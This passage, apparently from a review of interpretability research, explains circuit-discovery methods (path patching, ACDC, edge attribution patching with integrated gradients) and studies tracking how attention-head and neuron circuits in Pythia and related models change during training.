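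The number of heads in the circuit still depends on the criterion. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) returns to the task in GPT-2 small and searches for the smallest set of heads that reaches a sufficiency score of 0.9. Three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough, while no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. These three heads, in layers 7 and 8, can't replace the name movers that follow them. They presumably suffice because they carry the information that decides between the two names, and the rest of the model is still in place to act on it.

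### Testing a list of paths

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each occurrence its own copy of the input:

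f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, a researcher corrupts x₃ and leaves the other copies of the input clean. If the claim is right, the network's output shouldn't change. More generally, a hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and the test feeds the corrupted input to all the other paths at once. Pearl had already defined the effect this measures for causal models in general, and called it a "path-specific effect".

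Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In that account, the induction head's query and value come straight from the token embeddings, and its key comes through a previous-token head. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 0% means it is as inaccurate as claiming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the full model on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 55.2% when they revised the account so that the heads could also match several tokens in a row and receive information about the current token through first-layer heads.

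They then looked at individual words where the hypothesis still failed and found that one of the two heads was also raising the probability of words that had appeared earlier and were generally likely to recur, whether or not the preceding word matched. Adding the paths for this behaviour to the hypothesis brought the score to 73.5%. A head can therefore pass the usual tests for an induction head and still do much more than induction. The same is probably true of many heads that researchers track during training using prefix-matching scores.

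A high score on this test shows that the listed paths are sufficient, not that the list is complete. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical heads, any list that includes most of them will score perfectly.

### Pruning one edge at a time

To trace a circuit by hand, a researcher must choose the receivers, inspect attention patterns and decide which effects are large enough to follow up. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes ACDC as path patching applied iteratively.

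ACDC starts with the whole model as the circuit. It visits the components in order from the output back to the input and tests removing each component's incoming edges one by one. To remove an edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and edges removed earlier stay corrupted. After each removal, ACDC uses the KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. It leaves the edge out if the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ and restores it otherwise, so a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

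Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the name task, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score. With the KL divergence, ACDC found them, but only at very small values of τ. In one case, the order in which ACDC tried the edges also changed the result. Conmy and colleagues warned against treating the published circuits as completely correct, since the people who found them had probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some necessary ones.

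The bigger problem for studying training is the amount of compute path patching takes. Each edge needs its own forward pass, and a larger model has more edges and slower passes.

### Estimating every edge with a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that normally provides gradients for training. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

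(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is a loss such as the negative of the logit difference. The gradient ∇ᵥL states how fast L changes as the receiver's input changes, measured on the clean prompt. Suppose the sender's output changes by (−2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). The score is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

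The method is fast because a receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the gradient at that input is the same for every sender. The two forward passes give the change in every sender's output, and the backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver. Each edge then requires only the dot product of its sender's change and its receiver's gradient.

On three tasks with published circuits, EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC overall, although ACDC with the KL divergence did better on one. This is surprising because EAP only roughly approximates the patching effects that ACDC measures. Syed and colleagues got better results by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

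EAP can miss a component's effect where the loss is flat. Suppose a score equals a component's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates that the component has no effect. EAP can't use the KL divergence because it always causes this problem: it is at its minimum when the model runs unaltered on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero.

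Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. They called the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. If e and e′ are the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

In the example above, with m = 5 and an activation that changes in proportion to the embeddings, the gradient is taken at activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The true drop is 1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

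Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's and sometimes much more faithful. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, because it scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. On the name task, however, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

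For a search across many checkpoints, the speed probably outweighs this loss of accuracy. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Patching every edge in a model this size at 154 checkpoints, the number in a Pythia run, would take about 5 million forward passes for a single batch of prompts. EAP-IG would need a few passes per integration step at each checkpoint, or fewer than 2,000 in total. That number doesn't grow with the size of the model. This is why Tigges and colleagues chose EAP-IG to follow circuits through training.

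### Cutting a circuit from ranked edges

Turning a ranking of edges into a circuit requires deciding which edges to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, so that components with a negative effect are not excluded for their sign. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which adds edges one at a time. They then removed any component without an incoming or an outgoing edge, since it could not carry information from the prompt to the answer.

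The next step is to corrupt every edge outside the candidate circuit and see how much of the performance remains. Faithfulness is

(circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's average score on the task. If the logit difference is 3 on clean prompts, −3 on corrupted ones and 1.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. This test uses actual interventions, so errors in the gradient estimates can produce a circuit that is too large or that fails, but they can't make a bad circuit appear faithful.

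Tigges and colleagues used a binary search over sizes up to 5% of the model's edges to find the smallest circuit that reached their 80% threshold. Each step tests a size in the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if that circuit reaches the threshold and in the upper half if it doesn't. In a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small, this would take about 11 tests, while testing every size would take more than 1,600. The search relies on larger circuits being at least as faithful as smaller ones. This is generally true, but adding an edge with a negative effect can lower the score.

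Methods for choosing which edges to keep are still improving. Much of this work uses *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, obtained more faithful circuits by keeping edges whose scores were consistent across resampled sets of prompts and using integer programming to choose edges jointly rather than greedily. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes how the scores are computed, replacing ordinary gradients with a modified version called RelP, and reports that it works well for edges between heads and MLP blocks.

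A third approach uses gradient descent instead of a ranking to learn which edges to keep. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this has found circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP but have fewer than half as many edges. So a faithful circuit isn't unique, although researchers usually report just one.

Two circuits that share many components may not share a mechanism, whether they come from different tasks or different checkpoints. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems). The circuits' overlap, the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues recommended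 running each circuit on the other's task to test whether the two share a mechanism.

### Path patching in 2025 and 2026

Gradient methods have not replaced path patching. Researchers often use it to find out what each head does, now in models much larger than GPT-2 small. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) automated the backward search on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Any head whose effect differs from the average by a set number of standard deviations joins the circuit and becomes a receiver in the next round. To save time, they first discarded heads with fast pruning methods, one of which scores heads by how much their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of the heads on average and reduced the computation needed for path patching by between 60% and 93%. Pruning alone gave circuits that were too large, because it ignores how heads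 work together.

Several recently discovered circuits help models keep track of objects. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches the value and query inputs of each receiver separately, as Wang and colleagues did, and finds a circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads. The circuit's accuracy is 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for randomly chosen heads.

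Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B a description of what was in several boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". Using path patching, they found four groups of heads for objects in the original description and four corresponding groups for objects added later. The earliest groups in the two circuits had few heads in common. Yet these groups were the most interchangeable when Tang and colleagues patched activations from one circuit into the other, one group at a time, so different heads can perform the same function even within a single fully trained model.

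*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies the method to text that a model writes while reasoning. It uses activation patching to find the heads behind individual decisions, such as which premise to use next, and path patching to measure what passes between them. Patching about 3% of heads restored most of the correct behaviour in a corrupted run, and corrupting the same heads in a clean run largely removed it. The heads that retrieve the relevant facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers and harder to identify, because many heads each contributed a little.

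Studies differ in which components they freeze. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) restores every component after the sender to its original value, so it measures only the direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks respond to the patch. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results for an edge simply because an MLP block lies along it.

Path patching also works in hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies how such models look up a stored value. In one model, Nemotron-H, passing on only the changes in eight attention heads nearly reproduced the full effect, and holding those heads fixed sharply reduced it. In a related model with a second, later attention layer, part of the effect bypassed the heads under study.

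Freezing heads can show that an effect passes through them, but not that the path is specific to the heads being patched. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cases where a suggested answer in the prompt changes a model's choice. Its proposed circuit has "reader" heads, which attend to the suggestion, and "writer" heads, which pass it on to the output. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 when the writers were frozen. The writers evidently transmit the effects of many heads in those layers, so the path from readers to writers is much less specific than it would have seemed without the random heads as a control.

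## Repeating the circuit search at every checkpoint in Pythia

Gradient methods reduced the computation a circuit search needs, so researchers could repeat the search throughout a training run. Tigges and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in 2024, using the Pythia models. They wanted to know how long a circuit analysis stays valid. Most published circuits come from models at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often keep training the models they deploy, and if this further training rearranged the circuits, the published analyses would soon be out of date.

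Earlier work gave little guidance. Some studies found that components kept their roles once they had formed, but those studies followed small models for at most 50 million tokens. A Pythia run is about 6,000 times as long, so roles have much more time to change.

### Six models and four tasks

Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuits behind four tasks at all 154 checkpoints of the six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also measured how well the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models did the tasks, but searching those models for circuits would have taken too much computing power. The tasks all came from earlier interpretability research and were easy enough for small models to learn.

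| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary gave" for "John gave" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "Mary" for "Paul" | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | "1701" for "1732" | Probability of 33 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 32 |
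| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "key" for "keys" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that don't |

The study used 70 prompts for each of the first two tasks and 200 for each of the others. The circuits for pronouns and agreement consist mostly of MLP blocks, so nearly everything the study found about attention heads comes from the name and greater-than tasks.

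Tigges and colleagues ran the EAP-IG search at each checkpoint, with its 80% threshold and its limit of 5% of the edges. The threshold is relative to the model's performance at that checkpoint, so a circuit from early in training may account for much less behaviour than one from the end, even though both pass. Up to a fifth of the performance can come from edges outside the circuit, and they acknowledged that nobody has a definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

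### When the heads appear

All the models except the smallest eventually performed about equally well. Once a model began to learn a task, its performance seldom dropped much, although many models briefly assigned the wrong answer a higher probability just before they learned the right one.

Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn sooner. On the pronoun task, every model with more than 70 million parameters learned at about the same rate. On the name task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the fastest, while the two largest had learning curves more like that of the 160-million model. Existing Pythia results on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including one of science exam questions, levelled off in the same way. This was surprising because other researchers had found tasks that larger models learn faster.

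To find out what determines how quickly circuits form, Tigges and colleagues tracked induction heads, name movers and two other kinds of head. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the greater-than task. Copy suppression heads attend to earlier words that already have high logits and lower those logits. In GPT-2 small, this hurts performance on the name task because the heads lower the logit of the right name. In Pythia it helps, because both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the one that occurs twice.

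The researchers used a separate score for each kind of head and computed it for every head at every checkpoint. The copy score for name movers comes from the top-five test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. It measures what a head would copy if it attended perfectly to a name, even if it doesn't in practice.

Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models, and the models began to succeed at the greater-than task immediately after. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Copy suppression heads emerged over the same period, but how quickly and strongly they emerged varied from model to model.

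These dates are approximate. Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart at this stage, so the range for name movers covers only about four checkpoints, and two kinds of head that formed a billion tokens apart could seem to have formed together. The comparison between sizes also uses the earliest head of each kind in each model's circuit, and larger models generally have more heads, which gives them more chances of producing an early one.

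All the models saw the same text in the same order, so they might have learned at the same time because they had reached the same documents. The PolyPythias runs make this less likely, since they began to improve at about the same step regardless of document order.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that they could be "reasonably sure" the new heads were responsible for the new abilities, because the heads contributed most of the performance in each circuit and emerged as performance rose or just before. The first reason is causal evidence about a model with fixed weights, and the second is about timing. Together they make a good case that the heads produce the behaviour once they exist. But the researchers did not train a model without name movers to see whether it would learn the task some other way, and their result does not explain why the heads form when they do.

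### Heads that change roles

The scores of individual heads were much less steady than the models' performance. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (around step 2,000 of 143,000) and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion (around step 14,000). Near the end of training, the main successor head, L5H9, lost that role just as L11H0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

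L4H6 later returned to the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces the list of heads in this model's final name circuit, which includes L4H6 as an induction head. The four name movers on the list are in layers 8 to 10. A comparison that only checked which heads belonged to the circuit at two checkpoints could therefore miss a change like this.

Tigges and colleagues suggested that self-repair might explain why performance held up, but they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible, because if backup heads can take over within a single forward pass when a researcher ablates a name mover, they could also take over when training gradually removes one. The loss would then hardly rise, so gradient updates would do little to restore the original head. The matching dates for L5H9 and L11H0 fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which L11H0 improved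 first and made L5H9 unnecessary.

### How much the circuits overlap

To measure turnover across whole circuits, they compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the one at the final checkpoint. Like Hanna and colleagues, they measured overlap with Jaccard similarity. Two circuits of 20 components each that share 15 score 15/25, or 0.6.

The similarity fluctuated between checkpoints but rose overall. A weighted version that compares edges was smoother, rising slowly and staying high towards the end. Tigges and colleagues took this to mean that a model gradually approaches its final circuit while swapping components.

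The upward trend is only weak evidence that the circuit was settling down. If one of a circuit's 20 components were replaced at random every 5,000 steps throughout training, its similarity to the final circuit would still rise, because later checkpoints have fewer replacements left before the end. To tell whether the circuit was settling down, one would have to compare neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the rate of replacement fell.

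Some of the fluctuation may also come from the search. A component with a score near the cut-off can drop out of the circuit and return without any important change in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP and EAP-IG gave unstable circuits on one of its tasks in preliminary experiments, so it used ACDC instead. The changes in L4H6 and L5H9 are more convincing because they show up in scores that don't depend on the circuit search.

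Larger models needed more components to reach the 80% threshold. On the name task, the 70-million-parameter model had the smallest circuits and the 2.8-billion-parameter model the largest. Tigges and colleagues suggested that this is because more heads do the same job as models grow, instead of each head becoming more specialised. This fits the redundancy other researchers have found in GPT-2 small. However, the 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task, so its circuits show which edges preserve a very weak preference and are little evidence of how size affects a working circuit.

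### Three ratios for one algorithm

If the heads keep changing, the algorithm might be changing too. To check, Tigges and colleagues first used path patching to work out how the 160-million-parameter model does the name task at the end of training. The circuit uses 14 of the model's 144 heads and works much like the one in GPT-2 small. The copy suppression heads write directly to the output and don't depend on the S-inhibition heads.

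They then defined a ratio for each of the algorithm's three steps. Each ratio divides the effect of the heads that should carry out the step by the effect of all heads on the same target. All effects are absolute values, so a head that works against the right answer counts as much as one that works for it.

| Step | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Direct effect of name movers, negative name movers and copy suppression heads on the logit difference | Direct effect of all heads on the logit difference | Above 70% |
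| Steering the name movers | Effect of S-inhibition heads on the name movers | Effect of all heads on the name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads | Effect of all heads on the S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

At each checkpoint they classified the heads again. To count in the first ratio, a head needed a copying or copy suppression score above 10%. For a head to count as an S-inhibition head, corrupting its path to the name movers had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to the right name and increase their attention to the repeated one. For the third ratio, a head needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and they also checked its attention patterns to support the classification.

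An invented example shows how the ratio can stay the same while the heads change. Suppose two name movers have direct effects of 1.2 and 0.8, a copy suppression head has 0.5, and two unclassified heads have 0.3 and −0.2. The ratio is 2.5/3.0, or 83%. If the stronger name mover stops working and another head starts copying names with the same effect, the ratio is still 83%. If the replacement has the same effect but fits none of the classified types, the ratio falls to 1.3/3.0, or 43%.

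They computed the ratios for five models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 70-million model because it doesn't learn the task. They used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for the 160-million model, and about a third of the available checkpoints for the larger ones. The ratios stayed roughly level throughout and didn't change sharply when individual heads lost their roles. The larger models had the same main types of head as the 160-million model, plus duplicate-token heads, which it lacked.

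### Whether steady ratios mean a stable algorithm

Tigges and colleagues inferred from the level ratios that the algorithm is stable. If a model had replaced its name movers with an unfamiliar mechanism made of attention heads, the first ratio would have dropped, as it does in the last case of the example. The results are therefore good evidence that the later part of training didn't introduce a completely different set of head types.

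Smaller changes in the algorithm could go unnoticed because the first ratio adds together the effects of heads that do different things. In the example, suppose the combined effect of the two name movers falls from 2.0 to 0.5 while the effect of the copy suppression head grows from 0.5 to 2.0. The ratio is still 83%, but the model has gone from mostly copying the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. The third ratio has the same problem because it combines induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which find the earlier name in different ways.

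A similar change could occur within the second ratio. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself. A Pythia model could switch from one signal to the other during training, and its S-inhibition heads would still pass the three-part test. Researchers could detect such a switch by repeating, at each checkpoint, the experiment that separated the two signals in GPT-2 small, or by reporting each head type's effect separately.

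The ratios are also hard to interpret without a comparison. At a ratio of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads with no known role in that step, and the makeup of that half could change completely. The third ratio only requires an above-average score, which is a fairly low threshold. If 30% of heads met it and the effects were spread evenly, those heads would account for 30% of the total by chance. Scores for randomly chosen heads would show how much of the reported 50% or more is meaningful. The denominators exclude MLP blocks, so the ratios can't show whether these blocks took over part of the computation.

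A more basic limit is that Tigges and colleagues derived the three steps from the final circuit of one model and computed the ratios only at checkpoints where every type of head was already present. They would have excluded a checkpoint where the model did the task without S-inhibition heads, for instance. The results therefore can't rule out an earlier, different mechanism. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides some evidence of one, reporting that early Pythia checkpoints prefer the repeated name at a point when the head that later suppresses it is barely active.

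So the study supports the claim that once a model has assembled the final set of head types, those types keep accounting for most of the effect at each step, even as individual heads enter and leave the circuit. This is narrower than saying that the algorithm is stable over training, and it covers only one of the four tasks. For greater-than, pronouns and agreement, Tigges and colleagues reported when abilities appeared, how large the circuits were and how much they overlapped, but didn't test whether the algorithm stayed the same.

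### Whether analyses of finished models carry over

Tigges and colleagues concluded that if a circuit's algorithm survives the rest of pretraining, researchers should be able to learn something about earlier and later checkpoints by analysing one. They also concluded that if small and large models use the same types of head, researchers can sometimes save a great deal of computation by studying a small model. On the name task, both arguments hold up reasonably well for models that have already formed the circuit, if researchers apply them to types of head rather than to individual heads. The claim that L4H6 moves names, for example, would have been wrong for about 90% of the training run.

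The researchers chose tasks that small models can learn, and thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. They also cautioned that the similarities between sizes might be particular to Pythia, since all their models came from that family and shared an architecture and training setup. They didn't study fine-tuning, the further training on narrower data that many deployed models go through. An earlier, small-scale study found that existing mechanisms mostly remained in place after fine-tuning, but the Pythia results can't confirm this.

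Even if an algorithm were perfectly stable, that would not explain why it formed. Stella Biderman, who supervised the study, has since argued for research into the causes. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of a process shaped by data, objectives, architecture and optimisation. They argue that a science of AI should let researchers predict a model's behaviour from early signs in training and intervene when training goes wrong.

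Other researchers have started to test the design beyond the original models and runs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows attention heads through the training of Pythia 1B and two models outside the Pythia family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

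## Circuits whose parts change while behaviour stays the same

The name task was the only one on which Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stayed the same. For subject–verb agreement, they tracked nothing smaller than attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so it could stay in the circuit while the neurons that contribute to the task changed completely.

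### Agreement in Pythia-1B, neuron by neuron

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement to single neurons, using checkpoints of Pythia-1B and of ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Their prompts put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", so the model has to use the number of "guard" rather than "doctors" to choose "is" over "are". Each prompt is paired with one that differs only in the subject's number ("The guards near the doctors"). A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb in both sentences.

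Their basic measure is the agreement gap, G. It is the log probability of the verb that fits the first sentence minus the log probability of the verb that fits its partner, averaged over pairs. G is positive when a competent model reads the first sentence (G₁) and negative when it reads the partner (G₂). They gave any set of components two scores:

necessity = (G₁ − G_mean) / G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swap) / (G₁ − G₂)

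Both interventions replace the components' activations while the model processes the first sentence. For G_mean, the replacements are the components' average activations over many prompts, and for G_swap, they are the activations from the partner sentence. A necessity of 100% means that the model has no preference once the components stop carrying information. Sufficiency is the recovery score of activation patching, where the run on the first sentence receives the patch. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping these components' activations has the same effect as swapping the subject itself.

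Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position with RelP, a gradient method that treats each nonlinearity as locally linear, then tested the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them. Their measure of circuit size, k₅₀, is the smallest k for which the top k neurons are together at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They estimated it by testing values of k that were powers of two and interpolating.

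Up to step 512, the models chose singular verbs whatever the subject, so all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% right and the median 410M run got 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1B's internals, however, changed a great deal after step 2,000. The table shows the lower of each head's two scores.

| Step | k₅₀ | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
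|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The set of neurons shrank mostly by losing neurons rather than replacing them. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still there at the end. However, k₅₀ reached its lowest value at step 18,000 and then rose. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count also rebounded at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues thought this was probably because the model had come to rely more on neurons at the end of the prompt, which k₅₀ doesn't count. A broader comparison still shows the neurons' contribution becoming concentrated in fewer of them. At step 2,000, the 16 highest-ranked neurons supplied 18% of the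 sufficiency that a pool of 1,024 added beyond the heads alone, and by the end the top 16 supplied 65%.

### Which head a neuron feeds

The neurons at the subject can only affect the verb if something carries their information to the end of the prompt. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 did most of this, and by the end L13H7 did. To find out whether the neurons had moved to the new head, Yao and colleagues used a form of path patching. They first gave a neuron its value from the partner sentence and measured its sufficiency. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's value input from that position at its original setting, so that the change couldn't reach the verb through that head. The difference is the part of the effect that the head carries:

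routed sufficiency = Suff(neuron) − Suff(neuron, head blocked)

If a neuron's sufficiency is 5% normally and 1% with L13H7 blocked (invented numbers), four of the five percentage points pass through L13H7. For neurons at the end of the prompt that act after the head, they instead swapped the head's output and checked how much of the effect disappeared when they restored the neuron.

They applied this test to the 32 highest-ranked neurons. Early in training, these neurons worked mainly through L15H7. Neurons in the layers below L13H7 then began to feed both heads, and by the final checkpoint most of the neurons on either side were aligned with L13H7. L13H7 therefore took over many of the neurons that had been feeding L15H7. The test holds only the head's value input fixed, so it would miss a neuron that works by changing where the head attends.

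L13H7 was not an exact replacement for L15H7 either. L15H7 had taken the subject's number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end, L13H7 also took it from the preposition's position, about half as much as from the subject's, so part of the information now passed through the preposition before reaching the head.

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, L13H7. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. L13H7 carries the information to the end of the prompt, where three neurons promote the right verb and five work against it. Replacing the values of all these components with their averages lowered the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in their values from the partner sentence moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency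 of 83% (a complete reversal would be −3.48). Intervening on L13H7 and every neuron in the layers and positions they had searched, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

These figures describe only one route through the model. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and left out the first MLP block because removing it damages the model's predictions much more broadly. They also noted that L15H2 and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal. The circuit works about as well on sentences from Wikipedia (82% sufficient) as on the templates, but its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that determine the verb may therefore be specific to positions just after a noun.

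### How ten runs of the same model differ

The ten runs of Pythia-410M suggest that the shrinking seen in Pythia-1B is common but that its course varies a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified two of the runs as outliers from spikes in the loss. In the other eight, k₅₀ fell from 345–766 neurons at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In one of these runs, k₅₀ was still 178 at step 18,000, when it was below 30 in most of the others. In two others, it at least doubled after its low point.

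The outliers behaved differently. In seed 3, the loss spiked at about step 83,000, and the neuron count jumped at that point and then fell again. None of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final set, yet Yao and colleagues saw no corresponding drop in performance on agreement. In seed 4, the loss spiked at about step 123,000 and the model lost much of its ability to do the task. It relearned agreement before training ended, but its new set of 255 neurons included only one of the earlier 35. Seed 3 is the clearest case here of a model replacing its neurons while its behaviour held up, although a disruption in training evidently caused the change, rather than the gradual process seen in the other runs.

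The top three heads changed in every run, although the strongest head at step 2,000 was still the strongest at the end in four of the ten. In the other six, the new strongest head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The strongest heads at the end were all in the last third of the network, at an average depth close to that of L13H7 in Pythia-1B. The strongest head's general location therefore seems more predictable than its identity.

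Yao and colleagues suggested that the diffuse early circuit might serve as a scaffold for the sparser one, but left this to future work. Their results fit that idea, since most of the final neurons in Pythia-1B came from the larger early set. But they would also fit if training pruned a redundant circuit and the discarded neurons had not helped the others develop.

### Induction heads that retire and induction heads that stay useful

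Agreement circuits lose neurons and change heads, but each head in the table does the same job for as long as it is in use. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu asked what happens to induction heads that stop doing induction. The study used eight checkpoints of OLMoE and up to ten each of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B.

Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A occurs again later. A head's induction selectivity is its attention from the second A to the earlier B, divided by what uniform attention to other positions would give. At each checkpoint, the induction circuit consists of the heads with a selectivity of at least 50. The Jaccard similarity between the first and final circuits was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. At other thresholds, from 30 to 100, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

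These circuits contain only a few heads, so similar overlap figures can result from different changes. A circuit that begins with one head and gains two others has an overlap of 1/3 with its later self, as does a two-head circuit that replaces one head. OLMo's circuit only gained heads, while those in Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong ones. The two most selective heads in OLMoE's first circuit were L7H15, which fell from 165 to 3, and L6H1, which fell from 156 to 1. In Pythia, L5H7 fell from 164 to around the threshold, while L7H0, which was absent from the first circuit, reached 113.

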